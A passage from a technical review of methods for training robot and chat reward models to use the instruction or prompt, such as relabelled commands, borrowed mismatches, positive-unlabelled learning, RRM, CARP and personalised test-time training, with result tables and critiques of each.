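| The same, with relabelled commands | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| The same, with relabelled commands and clips | 0.845 | 0.806 |

Training without generated failures made the model worse overall, probably because nearly every video outside RoboArena had the top grade. Adding relabelled commands reversed most of the decline, but the model beat its starting point only when the team also added clips. That comparison somewhat favours clips, because the benchmark itself contains clipped videos. No run used clips without relabelled commands, so the table does not isolate what relabelling contributes.

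The average error also can't show whether the model uses the command correctly, because it combines results from clipped videos, relabelled commands and real attempts. A model can lower this average just by getting better at recognising unfinished tasks.

In three simulated tasks, Lee and colleagues found that more accurate reward models produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. They then used RoboReward-8B to train a real robot arm on two tasks, with 20 test trials each. The arm's success rate rose from 5 to 50 per cent at moving a toy monkey onto a towel, and from 10 to 80 per cent at pulling out a drawer. When a person gave the rewards, the arm reached 75 and 90 per cent. When Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a general model that Google trained for robotics, gave the rewards, it reached 10 and 45 per cent.

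These are large improvements, but the drawer task did not test whether the reward model could distinguish between drawers. The box had a single handle, so there was no other drawer for the robot to open by mistake.

### Borrowing commands from other tasks

A cheaper way to get mismatched instructions is to borrow them from other videos. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, trained a small reward model to predict progress that rises steadily through a matching video and stays at zero throughout an unrelated one. If R is the predicted progress, z the instruction, o the matching video and o′ the unrelated one, each with T frames, the loss is

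$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(R(o_{1:t},z)-\frac{t}{T}\Big)^2+\sum_{t=1}^{T}R(o'_{1:t},z)^2$$

Suppose a video appears equally often with its own instruction and with a mismatched one. At the last frame, the target is 1 with its own instruction and 0 with the mismatched one. A model that ignores the instruction does best by predicting 0.5 both times, while a model that uses it can get both right.

Zhang and colleagues also gave the model 5 to 10 rewordings of each instruction in their own demonstrations, with the same progress targets. Without the rewordings, the average correlation between predicted progress and time, measured over several wordings of each new task, fell from 0.74 to 0.52. They did not run an equivalent test without the unrelated videos, so the effect of the second half of the loss is unknown.

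An hour of further training with ReWiND's rewards raised a two-armed robot's average success rate from 12 to 68 per cent across five tasks. But a person told the system when the robot had succeeded, and each success earned a bonus, so the learned reward did not have to recognise the correct outcome by itself. Zhang and colleagues also found that the method didn't help a policy that confidently did the wrong task. They attribute this partly to a training rule that kept the policy close to its earlier behaviour, and partly to the time needed to unlearn the wrong behaviour.

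Liang and colleagues used borrowed instructions on a much larger scale for Robometer, whose training set has more than a million videos. They draw two videos of different tasks, such as putting a bowl on a table and folding a towel, and choose one of the two instructions at random. Robometer is trained to pick the video that matches the instruction and to predict zero progress for the other. Because the instruction is chosen at random, a model that ignores it can do no better than chance at picking the matching video.

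In half of these pairs, both members come from the same dataset. If they always came from different datasets, Robometer could often match an instruction to a video by recognising a laboratory's table or its style of writing commands.

Liang and colleagues tested the result with a grid that scores each video of an unseen task under every task's instruction. A good model gives high scores along the diagonal, where video and instruction match, and low scores elsewhere. Robometer had the clearest diagonal of the models they compared. In a separate test on six unseen datasets, Robometer picked the video that matched the instruction 97.6 per cent of the time, compared with 65.1 per cent for GPT-5 mini, which saw only the final frame of each video.

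When both videos showed attempts at the same task, Robometer picked the better attempt 82.5 per cent of the time. It was therefore more reliable at recognising the task than at judging how well the robot had done it. But the tasks in a randomly chosen pair tend to differ in several ways, so recognising any one difference is enough to choose correctly.

The next table shows the effect of removing one kind of comparison from Robometer's training. Ranking agreement is a correlation between the model's ranking of attempts at a task and the true ranking. The success gap is the difference in final score between successful and failed attempts. Both are measured on the unseen datasets.

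| Training comparisons | Ranking agreement | Success gap |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.643 | 0.320 |
| No pairs from different tasks | 0.560 | 0.260 |
| No lower-quality attempts | 0.585 | 0.235 |
| No rewound videos | 0.480 | 0.150 |

A rewound video plays part of a demonstration backwards, so that a robot picking up a cup seems to drop it. Removing these videos reduced performance the most. Pairs from different tasks also helped, and Liang and colleagues attribute their effect mainly to better grounding in the instruction. But both measures compare attempts at one task under one instruction, so the improvement could come from the model getting better at distinguishing success from failure in general.

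The starting model matters as well as the data. The team trained an enlarged version of ReWiND's network on Robometer's data with similar objectives, and its ranking agreement was 0.01. Robometer starts from a pretrained vision-language model, which has already learned a good deal about how words relate to images.

### Why small differences still get through

On RoboValue, Robometer's accuracy was 82 per cent with cross-task instructions but 29 per cent with minimally edited ones. RoboReward-8B's accuracy on the edited instructions was 13 per cent, although it had been trained on near misses. When Luo and colleagues trained robots with rewards from either model, the robots became more likely to open the wrong drawer.

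For Robometer, the most likely explanation is that its borrowed instructions are too easy to reject. Liang and colleagues included RoboReward's training set, which contains near-miss commands, but that set makes up only about 4 per cent of Robometer's videos. The explanation fits the pattern of errors, but nobody has retrained Robometer with more near misses and repeated the test.

RoboReward must have a different problem, possibly in how it handles commands that name the wrong object. Lee and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini conflicting instructions on this point when they had it check the grades. The rubric lists handling the wrong object as an example of a 1, but a later clarification lists the wrong object as an example of a 3. Under another rule, the checker must reject the example if the main object in the command doesn't match the one in the video.

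"Put the carrot in the pot", paired with the pepper video, could therefore be graded 1, graded 3 or dropped from the dataset. The planning instructions also require commands graded 3 or 4 to keep the original object. RoboReward may have been trained on few commands with a changed object, and some of those may have had inconsistent grades. Counting such commands in the published dataset would be a simple check. Retraining with a consistent rule would show whether the conflict matters.

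The wording of the commands may also reveal the grade. People wrote most of the original commands, while a language model wrote the replacements. If the replacements tend to be longer or more specific, a reward model can learn to give them low grades without comparing them with the video. Lee and colleagues reduced this risk by asking the language model to match the original style, and clips reduce it further because they pair original commands with low grades. Training a model on the commands alone would show how well wording predicts the grade.

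RoboReward's five-grade scale can produce ties, but ties explain only some of its errors. In RoboValue's object comparisons that did not end in a tie, the edited command still scored higher than the original 29 per cent of the time.

RoboValue may also use RoboReward in a way it wasn't trained for. RoboReward learned to grade a whole episode, whereas the benchmark measures how much the score rises between a video's first and last frames. But that can't explain why RoboReward confused one drawer with another in Luo and colleagues' test, which did not use that measure.

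Finally, the models may not capture enough visual detail. Lee and colleagues left the image-processing part of RoboReward unchanged during training, so that part could not learn new visual distinctions. Robometer receives eight frames of each video, and its developers shrank the training images to 240 pixels on the shorter side. This might be enough to recognise a drawer opening but not to identify a small object in a gripper. Nobody has varied these settings and measured the effect on one-detail edits.

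Flora and RynnValue did much better than Robometer and RoboReward on the same edits, so reward models trained for robotics are not bound to fail this test. The models differ in too many ways to tell from their scores which part of the training made the difference.

### When the new instruction is also true

A borrowed instruction that the video also fulfils is as much a problem in training as in testing. If a video shows a robot putting a cup on a plate and the borrowed instruction is "move the cup", a label of zero progress is a false negative. Many such labels would teach the model to reject correct behaviour.

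Near-miss instructions are riskier than randomly borrowed ones, because the more closely a new instruction resembles the original, the more likely the video is to fulfil both. Lee and colleagues guard against this by forbidding instructions that are easier than the original or that follow from it, but they rely on a language model to spot every such case.

In *CounterAlign*, Kondoh, Ota and colleagues (2026) train a reward model to score a short sequence of robot actions, given the current camera image and an instruction. They create training examples by swapping the instruction, the actions or both, but don't assume that every swapped example is wrong.

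When they swap only the instruction, they choose a new one that is moderately similar to the original and treat the result as a mismatch. They exclude less similar instructions because those are too easy to reject, and more similar ones because those might mean the same thing. When they swap both the instruction and the actions, they take the new actions from a demonstration of the new instruction in which the robot had a similar pose. Those actions might well suit the current scene, so they leave these examples unlabelled.

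The unlabelled examples are a mixture of matches and mismatches. Positive-unlabelled learning estimates the loss on the mismatches without identifying them individually. Let q be the assumed share of matches in the mixture, P the known matches and U the unlabelled examples. Let ℓ⁺ be the loss if the correct label is "match" and ℓ⁻ the loss if it is "mismatch". The standard form of the total loss is

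$$q\,\mathbb{E}_{P}[\ell^{+}]+\max\Big(0,\;\mathbb{E}_{U}[\ell^{-}]-q\,\mathbb{E}_{P}[\ell^{-}]\Big)$$

The subtraction removes the loss that the hidden matches should contribute. Suppose a tenth of the unlabelled examples are really matches, and labelling every example a mismatch gives an average loss of 0.50 on the unlabelled examples and 2.0 on the known matches. The hidden matches then account for about 0.1 × 2.0 = 0.20 of the 0.50. The remaining 0.30 comes from the mismatches, and only that part pushes the model towards lower scores. The maximum keeps the estimate from falling below zero, which could otherwise happen when a flexible model memorises its training data. The result depends on choosing a reasonable q.

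Kondoh and colleagues used the learned reward to train the robot policy π0.5, then tested the policy on altered versions of the LIBERO tasks. The table shows success rates in per cent, averaged over the benchmark's four groups of tasks.

| Training | Changed task | Moved objects |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of demonstrations only | 24.8 | 26.8 |
| Learned reward, no swapped examples | 31.3 | 37.5 |
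| With swapped examples labelled as mismatches | 31.8 | 38.8 |
| With a penalty for overconfident scores | 35.8 | 41.0 |
| With unlabelled examples | 40.5 | 37.5 |
| Full method | 41.0 | 40.8 |

Each row from the third onwards adds something to the row above. The full method also uses similar instructions to train the part of the system that estimates future reward.

Labelled mismatches alone made almost no difference. Adding the unlabelled examples raised success on changed tasks by 4.8 points but lowered it by 3.5 points when objects had moved. With 100 trials in each group, both differences could be due to chance. Kondoh and colleagues compared using the unlabelled examples with leaving them out, but they did not train a version that labelled those examples as mismatches, so the table can't show whether positive-unlabelled learning handles them better than that simpler approach.

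These results measure how well the policy performs, not whether the reward model ranks instructions correctly. The full method's 16-point gain over imitation on changed tasks is encouraging, but a reward learned without any swapped examples already produced 6.5 of those points.

### Relabelled successes and real failures

In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue that reward models need recordings of real bad behaviour, including failed, clumsy and dangerous attempts. Such recordings are scarce because they are costly to collect and developers often filter them out of datasets meant for imitation.

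They tested how often ReWiND, Robo-Dopamine and a prompted version of GPT-5 agreed with people about which of two attempts on RoboArena was better. Guessing would give 50 per cent agreement. The models reached 72 to 77 per cent for picking up and placing objects, but only 52 to 62 per cent for using tools. They often rewarded visible progress and missed the harm done along the way. In one video from the team's own robot, the instruction was to lift a lid and put it down without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models still gave high scores.

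Tian and colleagues doubt that altered demonstrations can replace real failures. A rewound video might look like a dropped cup, but it does not show how a robot behaves after its own mistake puts it in an unfamiliar position. To test whether real examples help, they gave GPT-5 descriptions of common failures, with or without videos of those failures, and then asked it to score new attempts. They report that GPT-5 agreed more closely with people and produced fewer serious false positives when it had the videos than when it had only the descriptions.

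This is evidence about prompting, not training. The descriptions also came from people's comments on attempts at the same task, so the benefit may be smaller for a task that nobody has seen a robot fail. Because each comparison uses one instruction, the model could get better at detecting spills and collisions without using the instruction more.

Relabelled successes may be nearly as good as real failures for training a reward model to detect wrong-object failures. For example, a video of a robot opening the upper drawer becomes a failure when it is paired with a command to open the middle one. But relabelling can't produce examples of spills or slipped grasps, because the videos still show clean demonstrations.

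The experiments fit this division. Adding relabelled commands and clips to RoboReward's training did not reduce its error on RoboArena's real attempts, which was 0.797 without them and 0.806 with them. When Liang and colleagues added failed attempts to Robometer's training, its ranking agreement on unseen datasets rose from 0.54 to 0.64.

Demonstrations of several tasks in the same scene are a promising source of harder mismatches. If a developer has one video of each of three drawers opening, pairing every video with every command gives three correct pairings and six in which the wrong drawer opens. The developer doesn't need a language model to check these labels, and a reward model can't identify the correct pairings from the scene or the type of movement alone. However, Fang and colleagues point out that robot datasets often include only a few of the tasks that a scene allows.

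## Can training make language reward models attend to the prompt?

Training can make language reward models rely more on the prompt, but researchers have tested most of the proposed methods only on ordinary benchmarks, where a model can improve without using the prompt more. The clearest gains come from training on pairs of similar prompts and from adapting the model to a user's past choices. In both cases, the researchers changed what the prompt or the user called for and checked whether the scores changed accordingly.

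### Responses borrowed from other prompts

The chat equivalent of pairing a robot video with the wrong command is to pair a prompt with a response to a different prompt. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, built such pairs from a preference dataset. For each prompt, they took the chosen and rejected responses from two other examples picked at random, which gave them four off-topic responses. They labelled the new comparisons by rule:

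- An on-topic response beats an off-topic one, even if annotators had rejected the on-topic response.
- Two off-topic responses tie.

For each prompt, this adds eight wins for on-topic responses and six ties. Each response wins four of the new comparisons under its own prompt and loses four under other prompts. A feature of the response alone, such as its length, therefore doesn't help on average.

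Most of the new comparisons were too easy to be useful. The team trained an ordinary reward model on about 700,000 original pairs and ran it on half of the new ones. They kept only those where the model's predicted probability differed from the label by at least 0.2, which left about 1.7 million out of 4.9 million.

Training on the combined data raised average RewardBench accuracy from 80.6 to 84.2 per cent. Accuracy rose from 51.5 to 65.6 per cent on the Chat Hard part and from 78.5 to 83.9 on safety, but fell from 94.6 to 90.6 on reasoning.

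The chatbots improved more. The table gives their length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent. The last column gives results for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chatbot on pairs of better and worse responses picked by the reward model.

| Reward model | Best of 8 | Best of 64 | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.9 | 40.5 | 33.5 |
| ODIN | – | – | 48.3 |
| RRM without ties | – | – | 51.7 |
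| RRM | 47.7 | 62.8 | 52.5 |

ODIN corrects only for length, yet it achieved about three quarters of RRM's gain with DPO. Much of RRM's benefit may therefore come from removing a bias towards long responses. The chosen response was the longer one in about 60 per cent of the original pairs, and the new comparisons made the lengths more balanced.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues did not test the finished model on changed prompts. The best hint that it uses the prompt more is its gain on Chat Hard. Most Chat Hard items come from LLMBar, where the wrong answer is often a polished response to a similar instruction. But a model can also improve on those items by giving less weight to polish.

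### Why an unrelated prompt is easy to reject

A model can fit all of RRM's labels without learning what the prompt asks for. For example, it could score a response 0 if the response is on a different topic from the prompt, and otherwise 5 plus a number for general quality. The invented scores below are for two essays and a recipe.

| Prompt | Essay for a congestion charge | Essay against it | Soup recipe |
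|---|---|---|---|
| Argue for a congestion charge | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Argue against a congestion charge | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Give me a soup recipe | 0 | 0 | 7 |

As RRM's rules require, the recipe loses under both essay prompts, and the essays tie under the recipe prompt. But the essay in favour of the charge wins whichever side the user asked for. Filtering out easy comparisons doesn't solve this, because a borrowed response rarely comes close to answering the new prompt. Robometer, trained on borrowed instructions, had the same weakness: it was much less accurate on minimal edits than on cross-task instructions.

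### Editing the responses

Other teams have confirmed that RRM usually helps. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also found that using random responses from other prompts was effective. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) kept RRM's ties between off-topic responses but replaced its other comparisons. Their method, Crome, uses a language model to list the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and to rewrite a response so that one of them is better or worse. The original and the rewrite form a new training pair.

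The table shows average RewardBench accuracy in per cent. A pairwise model reads both responses together, while a Bradley-Terry model scores each one separately.

| Starting model and type | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, pairwise | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B, Bradley-Terry | 79.1 | 83.5 | 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pairwise | 78.2 | 82.0 | 83.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Bradley-Terry | 72.7 | 78.2 | 80.8 |

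Crome's largest and most consistent gains over RRM were on safety. On Chat Hard, it did worse than RRM in three of the four rows.

Crome rewrites a response to make it better or worse for the same prompt, and the worse version is never the right answer to any prompt in the training data. A model can therefore learn from these pairs that factual errors are bad without comparing the response with the prompt. The ties teach the model to ignore differences between two responses when neither is relevant to the prompt. That should help it pass the prompt-swap test that Mao and colleagues used, but the topic-matching model in the example above would pass it too.

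Srivastava and colleagues also tested Crome on reWordBench, which paraphrases the input or adds irrelevant text without changing the right answer. The pairwise Gemma version beat the other models on 21 of 23 such changes. This is evidence that its rankings stay stable under irrelevant changes, but it doesn't show whether they reverse when a change to the prompt makes the other response better.

More recent methods also focus on the response. *DynaCF* (2026) edits surface cues in responses but keeps their main content. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates attributes such as length from the part of the model's internal representation that determines the score.

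### Training on similar prompts

An older experiment used harder mismatches. In *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) searched preference datasets for prompts that were similar but not equivalent. In one pair, the first prompt asks for the three primary colours in subtractive colour models (cyan, magenta and yellow), and the second asks for those in additive models (red, green and blue). A reward model can't tell which answer belongs to which prompt by recognising the topic alone.

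They added pairs of this kind to the training data of a 7-billion-parameter reward model. The table shows its accuracy in per cent, averaged over four datasets. Guessing would score 50.

| Scorer | Ordinary preference test | Right response for a prompt | Right prompt for a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.6 | 53.6 | 49.4 |
| With similar prompts added | 76.6 | 64.2 | 62.9 |
| People | – | 82.8 | 81.7 |

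The added pairs raised accuracy by 11 to 14 points when the model had to tell similar prompts apart, but by only one point on the ordinary test. A developer who looked only at the ordinary test would have missed both the original fault and most of the improvement. The free constant can't explain the improvement in the middle column, because both responses there share a prompt.

The repair also improved a chatbot that Shen and colleagues trained to answer questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. On 500 questions, human ratings of its usefulness rose from 50.9 per cent with the ordinary reward model to 57.8 per cent with the repaired one. The chatbot already stayed on topic with the ordinary model, and its relevance remained at about 92 per cent.

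These results call for caution because the team built the training and test pairs in the same way, which they acknowledge makes the comparison unfair. The model is also old, and the newer chat models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested were already much better at telling similar prompts apart. Pitis and colleagues provide better evidence that such training transfers. Their fine-tuning on preference reversals also improved accuracy on another team's test.

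### Recovering the prompt from the response

Lu and colleagues change the loss instead of adding mismatched pairs. Their method, CARP, uses the decoder described earlier to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the response. They expect the prompt to be easier to recover from a response that does what the user asked.

They trained the decoder on 20,000 prompts with four responses each. The four responses differ in style but answer the same prompt, so the decoder should learn to rely on the content they share. If e(x) is the representation of prompt x, u(y) a set of features extracted from response y, and L and b the decoder's learned parameters, the reconstruction error is

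$$s(x,y)=\lVert L\,u(y)+b-e(x)\rVert^2$$

As a check, the team rewrote responses to be longer or more flattering. The decoder had a lower error on the original response than on the rewritten one 87.7 per cent of the time, or 79.3 per cent when it was trained on only one response per prompt.

The reward model then trains on the chosen response y_c and the rejected response y_r with the loss

$$-\log\sigma\Big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)+k\big[s(x,y_c)-s(x,y_r)\big]\Big)$$

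where k sets the strength of the added term. Suppose the chosen response leads by 1 point. Ordinary training gives this pair a learning signal of 0.27. If the chosen response also has the lower error, so that the added term is −1, the signal rises to 0.50. If it has the higher error and the term is +1, the signal falls to 0.12. The model therefore learns more from pairs in which the preferred response also fits the prompt better. In the ideal case, its final score equals the ordinary score minus k times the error.

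The table gives RewardBench accuracy in per cent, including the team's own reproduction of RRM.

| Model and part of the benchmark | Ordinary training | RRM | CARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, overall | 83.2 | 85.9 | 86.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B, Chat Hard | 63.4 | 68.0 | 68.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B, safety | 89.7 | 81.0 | 88.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B, reasoning | 82.9 | 91.4 | 89.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, overall | 72.5 | 75.5 | 74.5 |

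CARP clearly beats ordinary training, but it leads RRM only slightly on the larger model and trails it overall on the smaller one. The team also chose k by its RewardBench accuracy, which favours CARP somewhat. RRM lowered safety scores and raised reasoning scores here, the reverse of its original results, so its effect on any one category may depend heavily on the training data and set-up.

When the larger model picked the best of eight responses, CARP raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 only from 48.3 to 49.9 per cent.

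Lu and colleagues tested whether the reward model could detect responses that drifted off topic. They compared two lengthened versions of a response, one of which strayed slightly from the question. The larger model scored the on-topic version higher 50.0 per cent of the time after ordinary training and 64.2 per cent with CARP. But this test changes the response and keeps the prompt fixed. One of the off-topic versions, about why the Kardashians are famous, ends by discussing social media and privacy. A reward model could give it a lower score for rambling without using the question.

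CARP might also miss the errors that topic matching misses. The team acknowledges that the decoder may favour a response that is on topic but factually wrong. Scoring the same responses under closely related prompts, before and after CARP training, would show whether the reward model had learned to use more than the prompt's topic.

### Learning from a user's past choices

A personalised reward model predicts which of two new responses a user would prefer, using examples of the user's past choices between responses as the criterion. The usual approach is to include these examples in the model's input, with each response labelled as chosen or rejected.

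In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models use the labels. They gave each model four labeled examples, then swapped the labels in some without changing the text. They kept a swap only if every simulated user consistent with the new labels would prefer the other new response. The flip rate is the share of initially correct predictions that changed after the swap.

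The average flip rate was 14 per cent, whereas random guessing would give 50. The models used the examples in some way, because including them raised one model's training accuracy on one dataset from 48 to 97 per cent, but its accuracy on new cases from that dataset was only 53 per cent. It may have relied on cues such as what the user had previously asked about. Telling this model to pay attention to the labels did not reliably help. Its flip rate rose from 6.8 to 9.0 per cent on the same dataset but fell from 20.8 to 8.2 per cent on another.

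The team's alternative, P-TTT, uses test-time training, which adjusts some of the model's weights for each user before scoring. Let k⁺ and k⁻ be the model's internal representations of a chosen and a rejected response, v a direction derived from the weights that produce the score, and η the step size. Each example changes the weights W as follows:

$$W \leftarrow W+\eta\,v\,(k^{+}-k^{-})^{\top}$$

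A new response then tends to score higher if it resembles the ones the user chose and lower if it resembles the ones they rejected. Because the examples are no longer part of the input, and swapping a label reverses the sign of that example's update, the model can't use the examples while ignoring their labels.

The team proves, for a simplified one-layer model, that swapping every label exactly reverses the examples' effect on one new response's lead over another. As in the drawer example, the ranking reverses only if that effect is larger than the model's default lead.

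P-TTT's average flip rate was 78 per cent. The table shows accuracy on new comparisons for Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smaller of the two models tested. MRM, the strongest competitor on average, also adjusts parameters for each user.

| Method | UF-P-2 (%) | UF-P-4 (%) | PersonalLLM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No user information | 49.9 | 58.4 | 48.8 |
| Examples in the input | 53.3 | 60.5 | 51.1 |
| MRM | 69.6 | 59.4 | 58.2 |
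| P-TTT | 75.4 | 64.0 | 61.3 |

The flip rate includes only predictions that were correct before the swap. If accuracy in the flip test matched overall accuracy, P-TTT was correct both before and after the swap in about half of cases, compared with about 8 per cent for models with the examples in their input.

This is direct evidence that P-TTT follows the stated preferences, but the test does not change the request itself, so it can't show whether the model would detect a good answer to a slightly different question. Both models were also very small (about 0.5 and 1 billion parameters), and a larger one might make better use of examples in its input.

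All the users were simulated. UF-P-2 has only two types of user, one that values helpfulness and one that values honesty. Both appeared in training, so the examples only have to reveal which type the user is. PersonalLLM is a harder test because half of its test cases came from users who were not in the training data.
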